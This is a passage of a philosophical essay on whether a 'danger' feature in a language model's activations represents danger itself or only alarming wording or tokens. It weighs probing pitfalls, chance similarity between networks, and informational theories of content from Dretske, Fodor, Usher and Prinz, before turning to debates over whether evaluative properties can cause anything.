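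A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between tools. Some prompts contained an irrelevant tag. When at least 80% of the training examples with the tag were paired with the search tool, the agents clearly overused search on maths problems. At 70% and below, the effect largely disappeared. In the 1,000 prompts with 40 exceptions, 96% of the alarming prompts are dangerous, which is well above that threshold, though it isn't known whether the threshold holds for other cues. Rewarding the agents for using a tool only when they needed it almost eliminated the shortcut without reducing accuracy.

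However, the features a network learns most easily aren't always the ones its activations represent most strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned to classify objects by colour, texture and shape. The activations of residual networks, a common design, were strongly biased toward shape, even though shape was the slowest of the three to learn. Lampinen and colleagues warn in *Representation biases* (2025) that such biases may cause researchers to miss features that matter to a network's behaviour unless they know in advance what to look for. So if a search finds a strong direction for alarming words and no clear direction for danger, the network may still be computing danger in a way that is harder to detect.

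Most of this evidence comes from small networks or image networks. Large language models learn from text in which danger and alarming wording often occur separately. For example, accident reports describe deaths in neutral language, and restaurant reviews praise desserts as "criminal". Keeping track of both danger and wording helps a model predict how such texts continue, so it probably has some information about each.

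But the problem can return when researchers look for the feature. If they train a probe on 1,000 prompts in which danger and wording always match, the probe may find a direction for alarming wording even if the network has a separate direction for danger. The probe would then fail on prompts where danger and wording don't match, but its failure would be evidence only about the direction it found, not about whether the network can recognise danger.

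### Similarities that arise by chance

Danger and alarming wording occur together because people use alarming words to describe dangers. Other correlations are accidental, and larger networks provide more opportunities for them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how such accidents can mislead researchers who compare networks. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes text and another processes images. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between networks rose with network size.

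Gröger and colleagues found that these scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. Linear CKA, a popular score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two networks agree on which inputs are similar. If both networks produce only random noise, with d activations for each of n inputs, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 activations, that is 0.8. The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so the best accidental match gets better.

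The correction is to shuffle the inputs. For networks that process captions and images, this means pairing the captions with the wrong images, recomputing the score, and repeating this many times. The shuffled scores show what chance alone produces, and a high threshold τ, which chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If τ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17. When researchers report the best match between layers, they also have to take the best match after each shuffle.

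Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different score, which measures how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Chance overlap on that score is only about 1% at any width. The networks therefore seem to converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but there is little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that neighbour overlap is a much weaker kind of agreement than the convergence the original hypothesis claimed.

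Landau and Keren take this finding as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. They describe it as a proof that larger models have more spurious correlations between their activations and "target properties". The result is actually about similarity between two networks, but a related problem affects probes. If a layer has several thousand activations, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on 1,000 prompts, even random ones. Shuffling the labels or testing on held-out prompts will expose this.

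Neither check helps with the disjunction problem. Wording matches danger in training, so the wording reader will do far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, and it will score 100% on held-out prompts in which wording still matches danger. Two networks can also be similar because both learned the wording rule. Landau and Keren themselves say that alignment scores cannot explain why a state has one content and not another.

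### The learned rule and the standard of error

An engineer who wants to know which rule the network learned can find out, at least in principle, by testing it on mismatched prompts and studying its weights. But even a complete answer may leave open the philosopher's question of what counts as an error.

A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, whether they come from a burning sofa or burnt toast. We call the response to toast a false alarm because the device is meant to warn of fire. If we judged it only by the rule it follows, it would have made no mistake. Similarly, even if researchers establish that a feature responds only to alarming words, it might represent alarming words and always be right, or it might represent danger and often be wrong. The second answer requires a standard separate from the rule the feature follows, and unlike the smoke alarm, the feature has no designer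 to supply one.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a demanding condition on such a standard. For the richer kind of representation that interests Wu, an error must be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an observer notices. Wu also separates the question of what fixes a state's content from the question of how misrepresentation is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories holds that the two go together, which seems right for the hot sauce case: if something fixes the feature's content as danger, its activity there is false without further explanation. Even so, Wu's condition is another reason not to let the researcher's label set the standard.

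The training loss is a more promising source, since a wrong answer during training raises the loss and changes the weights, whatever label a researcher later gives the feature. But the wording reader never gives a wrong answer on the 1,000 matched prompts, so the loss provides no reason to say that it was misrepresenting danger. Philosophers have also proposed standards based on normal conditions, on laws that connect a state to its causes, and on a state's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that none has won general agreement, and that such proposals repeatedly risk assuming the notion of meaning they are supposed to explain.

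## Informational theories of content

According to informational theories, a state's content depends on what the state reliably varies with or carries information about. This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on a researcher's label, because what activates a danger feature, and how often, is the same whatever anyone calls the feature. It is harder to say which of these facts determine the feature's content.

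### Dretske's two steps

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) uses a strict notion of information. As Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state R carries the information that S is the case if and only if, under given background conditions,

P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) < 1

On Dretske's definition, R carries the information that S when R makes S certain and S wasn't certain already. Unlike mutual information, this doesn't come in degrees. The wording reader that got 96% of 1,000 prompts right carried about 0.76 bits of mutual information about danger, but its answer "dangerous" doesn't carry the information that there is danger, because 4% of those answers are wrong.

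Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske was mistaken to require certainty, and Artiga and Sebastián add that it is extremely hard to find two states in nature where one guarantees the other. A neural network is an odd exception because the tokens determine the activations, so high activation of a feature guarantees that the text is one of those that raise it. If harmless messages can also raise a supposed danger feature, it carries information about the tokens, in Dretske's sense, but not the information that there is danger.

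Nothing can carry false information in this sense. *Representation and mental representation* (Rupert, 2018) gives the example of someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. Both animals activate the same unit in her mind, so the unit carries only the information "cow or horse". Dretske concluded that such a unit isn't yet a representation, because a representation must be capable of being wrong.

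In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added a second step, in which learning gives the unit a function. Suppose the unit sometimes causes a person to fetch a milking stool. This works out well only when the animal is a cow, so encounters with cows, but not horses, strengthen the connection between the unit and fetching the stool. The unit then has the function of indicating cows, and if a horse later activates it, it misrepresents the horse as a cow. The unit's sensitivity to cows also explains why it causes the person to fetch a stool rather than a saddle.

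Suppose developers reward a chatbot for urging people to get help, and the danger feature is high both on real emergencies and on the hot sauce message. If the chatbot is rewarded only in the emergencies, the feature acquires the function of indicating danger, and its activity on the hot sauce message is an error. But every success on the 1,000 matched prompts involved both danger and alarming wording, so the learning history doesn't favour either. The raters also see only the text, so they give the same reward for a convincing invented overdose as for a real one. Dretske's account therefore supports "danger as described" better than "danger itself".

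Rupert, who builds on Dretske, includes backpropagation among the processes that can help turn a mere detector into a mental representation. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how to change a network's weights after an error. It can change the weights leading into a feature as well as those leading out of it, which creates a problem for Dretske's account of error. If the chatbot had often lost reward because of the hot sauce message, training would probably have reduced the feature's response to the message, or that response's effect on the rest of the network. When a false alarm survives long training and still affects the output, training may never have penalised it much, in which case there is less reason to say that the feature acquired the function of indicating danger alone.

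Dretske had earlier tried to allow for error by distinguishing a learning period, when a state can't misrepresent, from the time afterwards, when it can. The learning period has a clearer end in a network than in a child, since developers usually stop changing the weights before they release the network. But messages like the hot sauce one also occur in training, and Artiga and Sebastián note that the original problem seems to return within the learning period. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't show that misrepresentation is possible.

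### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed that the current dependencies among a state's causal connections determine what the state represents, regardless of its learning history. A state represents A, and not B, if As cause it, Bs cause it only because As do, and As would still cause it if Bs didn't.

Small foxes make Joan think "cat" only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect on her, small foxes would stop having it too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think "cat". Her thought therefore represents cats, and is false when a fox causes it. Fodor conceded that this treatment of error is in a sense purely formal, because it doesn't explain what makes one connection depend on another.

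For the danger feature, we have to ask whether it would still respond to alarming words if it didn't respond to danger. With Joan we can only imagine the change, whereas with a network we can edit the weights and look. Take a small network in which an activation g is 1 if the facts described add up to a danger or if the wording is alarming, and 0 otherwise. The feature f is

f = c × g

where c is a weight of 1. We can stop f from responding to danger by setting c to 0, and then alarming words don't raise it either. Or we can cut the connections that carry the facts to g, and then alarming words raise f as before. Both edits make f insensitive to danger, but they give opposite answers to Fodor's question.

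The same choice arises when we stop f from responding to alarming words. If we set c to 0 in both cases, each response depends on the other. If we cut the specific connections in both cases, neither depends on the other. If we set c to 0 to stop the response to danger but cut the specific connections to stop the response to wording, the response to wording depends on the response to danger but not the reverse, so the feature represents danger. The opposite combination makes it represent alarming wording. It is hard to justify treating the two responses differently, or choosing one combination over the other.

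A philosopher might answer that we should consider the smallest change that removes the response. We could measure a change by how far the weights move. But in many networks, multiplying the weights leading into a unit by ten and dividing those leading out by ten leaves the output the same, and it can alter which change is smallest.

We can also interpret the counterfactual by imagining that the network is retrained on different data. If the labels hadn't followed danger, the network probably wouldn't have associated alarming words with the answer "dangerous", but it might have learned to recognise danger even if alarming words hadn't accompanied it. This gives the asymmetry Fodor needs, and it favours danger. However, a retrained network has new features, and it may be unclear which of them corresponds to the old one. On the matched prompts, the labels also followed wording exactly as well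 as danger, so the result depends on how the labellers would have labelled prompts where the two differed. This reading also makes content depend on training history, whereas Slater describes Fodor's dependencies as synchronic, meaning that they hold at a single time.

Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory seems to imply that the feature represents tokens rather than danger. A danger described by a user can raise the feature only through the tokens, so if the feature stopped responding to tokens, it would stop responding to danger. The reverse isn't true, because a false report of an overdose would still raise it. A defender of Fodor can reply that no particular sentence is necessary, since there are endless ways to describe a danger and the feature could stop responding to any one of them while still responding to danger. But this doesn't rule out that the feature represents the whole set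 of texts that raise it.

### The strongest statistical link

Marius Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), and Chris Eliasmith gave up the requirement of certainty and compared probabilities instead. On their view, a state represents whichever of its possible causes it has the strongest statistical link with. For a state R and a candidate S, Usher measures the link by

log [P(R | S) / P(R)]

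Since P(R) is the same for every candidate, the best candidate is the one that makes R most probable. Usher also requires S to be more probable given R than given any other state. A state that responds to all mammals therefore doesn't represent dogs if dogs are more probable given another state.

This theory allows for many errors. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms about danger. Similarly, suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 describe real dangers. Its danger feature is high on 90 of these and on 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. About 85% of the feature's high activations are false alarms, but it is still 18 times as likely to be high on a message that describes a real danger as on a harmless one.

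For danger to be the feature's content, though, the feature must also carry more information about danger than about the wording or the tokens. Suppose 500 of the messages contain alarming words, and the feature is high on 480 of them. The last column of the table gives the mutual information averaged over all the messages, which is the measure Harding uses.

| Candidate content | Messages | Feature high on | Average mutual information |
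|---|---|---|---|
| danger | 100 | 90% | 0.03 bits |
| alarming wording | 500 | 96% | 0.23 bits |
| a text in the set that raises the feature | 585 | 100% | 0.32 bits |

Wording scores higher than danger on both measures, and the tokens score higher than wording. Danger could score higher than wording if the numbers were different, but nothing can score higher than the tokens, because they determine the activations.

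Artiga and Sebastián raise the same objection about the brain. Researchers think the fusiform face area represents faces, but its activity probably has a closer statistical link with earlier activity in the visual system, or with things that merely look like faces. Eliasmith suggested that a brain state cannot represent anything the brain computes it from. In a language model, this rule would exclude the earlier layers and arguably the tokens, but not the property of looking like a report of danger. It would also exclude too much, since a feature that detects closing brackets presumably represents something about the text.

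In another of Artiga and Sebastián's examples, a predator avoids honeybees and also avoids droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like bees. If bees evolved to look less like typical bees, droneflies could come to activate the predator's "bee" state more reliably than bees do. On Usher's theory, the state would then represent droneflies, but that wouldn't explain why the predator avoids them, since they are good to eat. Artiga and Sebastián also object that the theory makes content depend on how common bees are, so that killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Usher's version, which compares how probable the state is given each insect and therefore ignores how common the insects are.

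On Usher's theory, a feature's content can change while the network stays the same. If users adopt new slang and begin to describe overdoses in cheerful words, the feature will respond to fewer dangers, and the theory could imply that it now represents something else. It is more natural to say that the feature still represents danger but misses more cases of it. Usher accepts that content follows current correlations, and supports this with an experiment by Freedman and colleagues. Some cells in monkeys' brains responded to cats while the monkeys were sorting cats from dogs. When the task changed, the cells came to respond to a different property, such as having long legs, and Usher says that they then represented that property. But the monkeys had also learned a new task, so a theory based on learning history could imply the same change in content. The slang case is a better test of the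 difference between the theories because the network learns nothing new.

Informational theories have a good reply to the more contrived disjunctions. Rupert considers someone who greets John by name many times and once says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. The content "John or Tom" fits every case so far, but it probably overfits and so would predict new cases badly. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche likewise propose comparing hypotheses about meaning with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises hypotheses with more adjustable parameters. This reasoning counts against "danger or hot sauce" as the content of a danger feature. It doesn't favour "danger" over "alarming wording", which is also a simple hypothesis and may predict the feature's future activity better.

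Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's cannot easily allow for states that are reliably wrong. In her example, if nothing really has the colours we see, our experiences of colour always misrepresent. Similarly, if nothing can be bad for a neural network, a feature with the content "I am in danger" would always misrepresent. But the feature could never have varied with danger to the network, so these theories would probably give it some other content and count it as accurate.

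### Prinz on registering and representing

Jesse Prinz's *Gut Reactions* (2004) is the fullest attempt to explain how an emotion that responds directly to one thing can represent another. Prinz follows William James in holding that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. When we see a snake, our heart races and our muscles tense. Prinz holds that fear is the perception of these changes but that it represents something else.

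Pineda's *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?* explains the distinction between registering and representing. A state registers whatever reliably causes it to become active, and it represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. In Prinz's phrase, a mental representation is "set up to be set off by" what it represents. Fear registers a racing heart, but it represents danger because it evolved to be set off by danger. Prinz argues that running away when afraid would make little sense if fear represented only a racing heart.

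Prinz compares emotions to the concept of a dog. We recognise dogs by features such as their four legs and barking, but what makes something a dog is its genome, which we can't see. Prinz calls these features the concept's nominal content and the genome its real content. For fear, the nominal content is the bodily changes and the real content is danger. The real contents of emotions are therefore their formal objects.

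On this theory, a danger feature could register tokens and represent danger. Its closest statistical link is with the tokens, but that link would only determine what it registers. The feature could respond normally to the word "deadly" and still misrepresent the hot sauce as dangerous. But this requires that training gave the feature the function of being set off by danger, and that danger can be a cause at all. Prinz takes the idea of a function from Dretske and from function-based theories such as Ruth Millikan's.

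Pineda objects that natural selection favours traits for their effects and not their causes, so fear must have evolved because it did something useful, not because danger causes it. On Prinz's view, the changes that prepare the body to run come before the fear, so it is unclear what the fear adds. Pineda points out that Prinz can't reply that fear monitors these changes and makes behaviour more flexible, because he denies that fear has the function of carrying information about the body. The objection is weaker for a danger feature, which comes before the chatbot's answer and can influence it, so training could have strengthened the feature because of its effects. But an account based on these effects still has to explain why the feature represents danger and not alarming wording.

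Prinz's account also requires fear to respond reliably to danger. Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, splits this requirement into two conditions, that we feel fear when there is danger and that we wouldn't feel it if there weren't. She doubts that most emotions meet either condition, and argues that even a predictable fear of bears needn't track danger as such. A danger feature may likewise respond only to certain topics, such as weapons, poison and fire. If so, a museum's description of a sword would activate it, but a message about a barbecue inside a tent might not. Morag leaves open the weaker view that emotions aim to track danger even if they often fail. That view could still support Prinz's idea of what fear represents, but not by appeal to correlations between fear and danger.

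### Ballard on arbitrary signs

Prinz compares emotions to the beep of a radar detector. The beep represents police radar because police radar reliably causes it and because someone set it up to signal radar. It has no parts that describe the radar, and a buzz would work just as well. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, objects that the link between an emotion's feeling and what it represents isn't arbitrary in this way. It would be very strange for the feeling of disgust to represent beauty, even in a creature in which beauty reliably caused disgust and evolution had set up the connection. On Prinz's theory, this pairing would be no stranger than a detector that buzzes instead of beeping.

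The natural reply is that feelings suit values because of what they make us do. Disgust makes us withdraw, which is an odd way to respond to beauty. Ballard answers that how good or bad an emotion feels can vary independently of its effect on motivation. We may pity Anna Karenina, for example, without any urge to help her. Psychologists have also found that liking something and wanting it depend on separate brain systems. Ballard therefore argues that no part of the perceptual theory explains why some feelings suit some values, and concludes that the theory is false. In later work with Daniel Shargel, Prinz himself raised a similar worry that informational theories treat mental states as "arbitrary symbols".

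A defender could deny that a theory of content has to explain this. It might be a fact about our feelings, or about our difficulty imagining very different creatures. This reply seems reasonable if we only want to know what fear represents, but it gives up the idea that the feeling itself helps to reveal the value.

The objection may have force against Prinz, but it matters little for a feature that involves no feeling. Nobody expects the direction (0.5, −1, 2) to suit danger better than it suits beauty. If developers retrain the network from different random starting weights, the direction for danger will probably differ, but it can do the same job. An arbitrary direction can represent danger, just as the arbitrary word "danger" does.

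A feature may also be non-arbitrary through iconicity, in which something represents partly by resemblance, as a picture or a map does. Ballard sees some promise in this idea. If a danger feature is low at 500 mg of Tylenol, higher at 4,000 mg and higher still at 8,000 mg, the order of its activations matches the order of the dangers. A beep lacks this resemblance, but the activations match the size of the typed number just as well. To test whether the feature tracks the danger or the number, researchers could use a medicine that is more dangerous to stop than to take, so that the danger rises as the number falls.

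### Herzberg on perceiving and registering

Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, asks whether emotional feelings represent anything at all. He uses the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between perceiving something and merely registering it. Some bacteria respond to light by moving to water with little oxygen, which is good for them. We can explain this completely by how light affects the bacteria and why the response helped them survive. Saying that they represent the oxygen level, accurately or not, would add nothing to the explanation.

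Burge holds that perception requires constancies, which are ways of picking out a stable object or property from changing stimulation. For example, we see a tilted plate as round even though it casts an oval image on the eye. Prinz counts fear as perception because it occurs in a system dedicated to receiving information and because danger systematically triggers it. Herzberg replies that mere registration can also meet these conditions. A useful function doesn't show that a feeling represents danger either, since the feeling could help us cope with danger without representing it.

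Prinz could answer that fear has a constancy, because a snake, a cliff and a doctor's bad news can all produce it. Herzberg accepts that this is an empirical question but thinks such a constancy would be hard to find, since danger affects our bodies through many indirect routes. The common response to snakes and cliffs might also come from separate triggers that happen to cause the same bodily changes.

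Researchers can look for something similar in a danger feature. They could rewrite the message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol in many ways, including in French and as a dry medical note, and then change only the dose in each version. If the feature stays high whenever the dose is dangerous and falls whenever it is harmless, it tracks something more stable than the wording. But this test can't show whether the feature tracks danger itself or danger as the message describes it.

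A feature that fails the test might still represent something. Burge's condition is about perception, and a feature in a language model may be more like a concept or part of a belief. Herzberg himself thinks we can represent danger by applying a concept of fear to a feeling. The concept has places for the dangerous thing and the person it threatens, and other mental states fill them.

This also answers another of Herzberg's objections to Prinz. Danger is a relation between a situation and someone it threatens, and Herzberg argues that we can't perceive a relation without perceiving at least one of the things it relates. Through a feeling of fear alone, we perceive neither the snake nor, in many cases, the person in danger. A single danger feature may have the same limitation. A feature that is equally active whichever bottle Ana drinks from doesn't by itself represent her as being in danger,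 but it might do so together with other activations that vary with what the bottle held.

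## Whether value can cause anything, and what follows for informational theories

Informational theories can make danger the content of a feature only if danger can cause the feature's activity or vary lawfully with it. Some philosophers think that value can do neither, and their view leads to a short argument:

1. A state represents a property only if the property causes the state or has a lawful link to it.
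2. Evaluative properties are non-natural.
3. Non-natural properties cause nothing and have no lawful links to anything.
4. So no state, in a brain or a network, represents an evaluative property.

Dretske, Fodor and Usher all accept something like the first premise, though they disagree about the link. The second premise comes from G. E. Moore, who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness isn't the same property as pleasantness or any other natural property. For any natural property, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. According to Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, non-naturalists today hold that properties such as wrongness are causally inert, whereas naturalists hold that they are ordinary natural properties that cause and help explain things. The third premise claims more than causal inertness, because a property could be inert and still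 have a lawful link to something.

The argument also has implications that most people would reject. If it is sound, people can't have beliefs about wrongness either, and non-naturalists can't even think about the property their theory describes. Werner (2020), in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, calls this the metasemantic challenge. Werner gives up the first premise and adopts an account, based on Imogen Dickie's work, that ties what a belief is about to how people justify it. This account may explain how people can have beliefs about wrongness, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a direction in activation space, which has no justification.

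### Explaining a judgement without mentioning value

Gilbert Harman reached a similar conclusion in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) without relying on Moore's metaphysics. In his example, someone turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. Harman compares this observer with a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. We have to mention the proton to explain the physicist's thought, because it made the trail, but we need only the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook to explain the moral judgement. Similarly, the tokens and the weights completely explain why a danger feature activates strongly on a message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol.

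Ralph Wedgwood argues in the same way about emotions. Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, illustrate the argument with a mother who arrives early at her son's school, sees other children mocking and pushing him, and becomes angry. What she saw and her disposition to get angry at such things explain her anger, which seems to leave nothing for a value to explain.

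Milona and Naar reply that this reasoning would also imply that vision isn't about shapes. If we look at the round opening of a jar from above and then from an angle, the light forms different patterns on the retina, but we see a circle both times because the visual system interprets the light according to fixed principles. Those patterns and principles explain the experience, but the jar's roundness also causes it, since we wouldn't have seen a circle if the jar hadn't been round. They add that we shouldn't describe the cause of the mother's anger too narrowly. She would have been just as angry if the children had taunted her son for being tall, so her anger doesn't depend on the pushing in particular. It may depend on her having a reason to help him or to retaliate.

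Nicholas Sturgeon made a similar reply to Harman in "Moral Explanations" (1985). If the children had been doing nothing wrong, they wouldn't have been burning a cat, and the observer wouldn't have judged that they were doing wrong.

But this kind of dependence is easy to find. If a car's shadow hadn't reached the crossing, the car wouldn't have hit the cyclist, but the shadow didn't cause the collision. People with absurd moral standards can also pass Sturgeon's test. A man who objects to burning the cat only because it wastes petrol can say that if the children had done nothing wrong, they wouldn't have wasted petrol, and he wouldn't have objected. Sturgeon can answer that physicists also rely on background theory when they say that without the proton there would have been no trail. That is fair, but then we can't use the test to decide which background theory to trust.

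To apply the test to the Tylenol message, we ask whether the feature would have been low if the dose hadn't been dangerous. The answer depends on how we imagine removing the danger. If the user had taken 500 mg and said so, the feature would have been low. But if human livers could tolerate 8,000 mg and the message and the network were the same, the feature would have been just as high. Milona and Naar would tell us to consider the nearest possibility, which is presumably the smaller dose. But this would show only that the feature depends on the dose, which is a natural fact.

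Milona and Naar also concede that their comparison with vision is less secure when an emotion rests on testimony, and a chatbot reading a user's message relies only on testimony. The reliance on testimony matters more for whether the chatbot could know about danger than for whether its features could be about danger, and the same is true of the pharmacist at the poison centre.

### Varying with value by varying with the facts

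A state can vary with value even if value causes nothing. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some natural respect, a principle called supervenience. If two overdoses are exactly alike in the drug, the body and everything else, one can't be dangerous and the other safe. So a state that varies with the right natural facts will also vary with the value that depends on them. An informational theorist could require information to rest on laws of nature, and the connection between cruelty and wrongness doesn't look like such a law. But a theory that only compares probabilities, such as Usher's, has no reason to exclude that connection, so the third premise is false for such theories.

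However, the natural facts always do at least as well as the value. Let N be all the natural facts, V the value and R the state. Since N settles V, N screens off V, just as the tokens screen off the danger:

Pr(R | N, V) = Pr(R | N)

It follows that V can never carry more information about R than N does:

I(V; R) ≤ I(N; R)

Suppose a third of the dangerous messages a chatbot receives are about overdoses, a third about house fires and a third about barbecues in tents. The danger feature is high on 95%, 90% and 40% of them respectively, so it is high on 75% of dangerous messages overall. On Usher's measure, overdoses have a stronger link with the feature than danger does. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so some specific kind of danger will always have at least as strong a link with the feature as danger in general.

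If the feature is high on 90% of each kind of danger, every kind ties with danger itself. Danger then becomes a better candidate than overdoses, for the reason Milona and Naar give about the mother: no particular kind of danger makes the difference. But danger still has a rival in a very long disjunction that lists every natural way of being in danger ("an overdose, or a house fire, or a barbecue in a tent, or ..."). The disjunction applies to exactly the same situations as danger, so no correlation can separate them. Schroeter and colleagues raise the same problem for fear, asking why it should represent danger and not some purely descriptive property.

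A naturalist can reply that danger and the disjunction of the listed situations are the same property under two descriptions, so we don't have to choose between them. Someone who rejects this can say the situations have nothing in common except being dangerous, so danger is the only real property that unites them. Which reply is better depends on what kind of property danger is.

### Danger as a raised probability of harm

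On a simple naturalist account, a situation is dangerous to a person if it makes harm to that person sufficiently more probable:

Pr(harm | person, situation) − Pr(harm | person, normal circumstances) > t

where t is a threshold. This explains why a situation can be dangerous to one person and not another. In Milona, in *What “Values” Are Emotions About?*, the example is a trained lifeguard, for whom it isn't fitting to be afraid of jumping into the deep end of a pool. On the probability account, that is because she is very unlikely to drown.

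The harm is in the future and may never happen, so it can't cause the feature to be high now. But the raised probability of harm exists now, because the drug is already in the user's body. A user who took 8,000 mg is in danger even if a hospital treats him in time, just as a glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together, even if it never breaks. Taking the tablets leads the user to write the message, which raises the feature, and may later damage his liver. The feature can therefore vary with the later damage although neither causes the other.

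The feature tracks the risk of harm more closely than the harm itself. If two users take the same dose and send identical messages, the feature is equally high for both, even if one recovers and the other doesn't. We should expect this if the feature represents danger. The user who recovered was still in danger, so the feature's high value was accurate for that user too.

The objection that danger can't cause anything is an instance of a general puzzle about dispositions. One might argue that a glass breaks because the bonds between its molecules are weak, not because it is fragile. Likewise, the chemistry of the dose might leave nothing for the danger to cause. The same argument would count equally against the solubility of sugar, so it gives no special reason to think that danger is inert.

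Milona notes that philosophers disagree about whether being dangerous is itself evaluative or only a basis for value, and follows the custom in emotion theory of treating it as evaluative. Defining danger as the probability of harm may not remove the value from it, because harm itself seems at least partly evaluative. Suppose one path carries a 50% chance of a bruise and another a 1% chance of death. Going by probability alone, the first path is more dangerous. To count the second as more dangerous, we have to weigh each harm by how bad it is. A naturalist could measure badness in years of life lost, but choosing that measure already involves a view about what matters.

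This dispute matters less for a danger feature than it might seem. If danger is a natural property, an informational theory can allow the feature to represent it. If danger is partly non-natural, the feature might still represent the probability of injury or death. It would then be in error when it activated strongly on the harmless hot sauce or stayed low on a calm message about a barbecue in a tent.

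### Danger, offensiveness and wrongness

Danger can affect what people write even if nobody recognises it at the time. For example, a coroner's report may describe two campers who died beside a barbecue that neither thought was dangerous.

Offensiveness affects what people write mostly by making them angry. Their anger is a natural fact with many effects, but the target of a remark can laugh at an offensive one or be furious at an innocent one. If the target laughs, the remark is presumably still offensive because anger would be fitting, and non-naturalists think this sort of fact has no effects. If we instead define offensiveness by how people respond, it can be a cause, but it becomes a fact about those people.

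Wrongness is the hardest value to treat as a cause. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes witnessing a brutal stabbing and asks how we could perceive that it is wrong, since wrongness has no size, colour, smell or sound. The victim's pain has effects, but pain isn't the same as wrongness. Tsu gives examples in which hurting someone or lying isn't wrong, including a nurse who hurts a patient while drawing blood and players who lie in a game of bluffing.

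Sturgeon thinks moral facts can explain historical events. One of his examples is that widespread opposition to slavery arose where it did because slavery there was much worse than earlier forms. This is plausible history, but the suffering of enslaved people seems to explain the opposition equally well, without the further fact that their suffering was wrong. A naturalist can reply that the wrongness partly consists in the suffering. Still, if a neural network feature varies with suffering and with people's verdicts, it is hard to find anything about its activity that only wrongness could explain.

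### Whether evaluative terms have a natural shape

If wrong acts had a natural property in common, a network could learn to detect it. John McDowell suggested in 1981 that they might not have one, an idea philosophers call shapelessness. Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context* that supervenience doesn't guarantee that the things we call cruel, for example, will look like a group to someone who describes them in purely natural terms. We may need to understand the word "cruel" to see why they belong together.

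Shapelessness is a claim about all actual and possible cases, not just the claim that the natural pattern is too complicated for us to describe. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that shapelessness is true for all we know, and he comments that it could also be false for all we know.

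Shapelessness does not support the second premise of the inertness argument. Väyrynen points out that pain may be shapeless too, because creatures with very different bodies could all feel pain without sharing any physical property. Few people would conclude that pain causes nothing. Conversely, Moore allowed that all good things might share a natural property, even though he thought goodness was something further. So whether a property is shapeless does not determine whether it is natural.

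However, shapelessness conflicts with the probability account of danger. Some evaluative terms, such as "cruel" and "courageous", seem to both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call them thick. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks such concepts are irreducible must also accept that they are shapeless. If "dangerous" is one of them, then no formula about the probability of harm can capture everything it applies to. The account does well on overdoses and fires, so it is up to its critics to find dangers that it misses.

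### Learning a pattern from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness by appealing to how we learn moral terms. We hear "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones. According to Tsu's summary, they hold that we couldn't do this unless wrong acts shared some natural pattern that finite minds can pick up.

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that moral judgement depends on general rules. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we learn moral concepts from examples, but he denies that the examples must be similar in a way that only a believer in general rules can accept. A particularist might say that cruel acts resemble one another in being cruel. It is harder to say this about a network that starts with random weights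 and receives only tokens, because every distinction it learns must be a distinction between strings of tokens.

Paul Churchland uses such networks to defend particularism. As Tsu explains, Churchland thinks that cases falling under one moral concept produce patterns of activity that resemble each other without all having something in common. The patterns cluster around a prototype, a set of central features that typical cases have and unusual cases have only in part. We recognise a new case by its similarity to the prototype, not by applying a strict rule.

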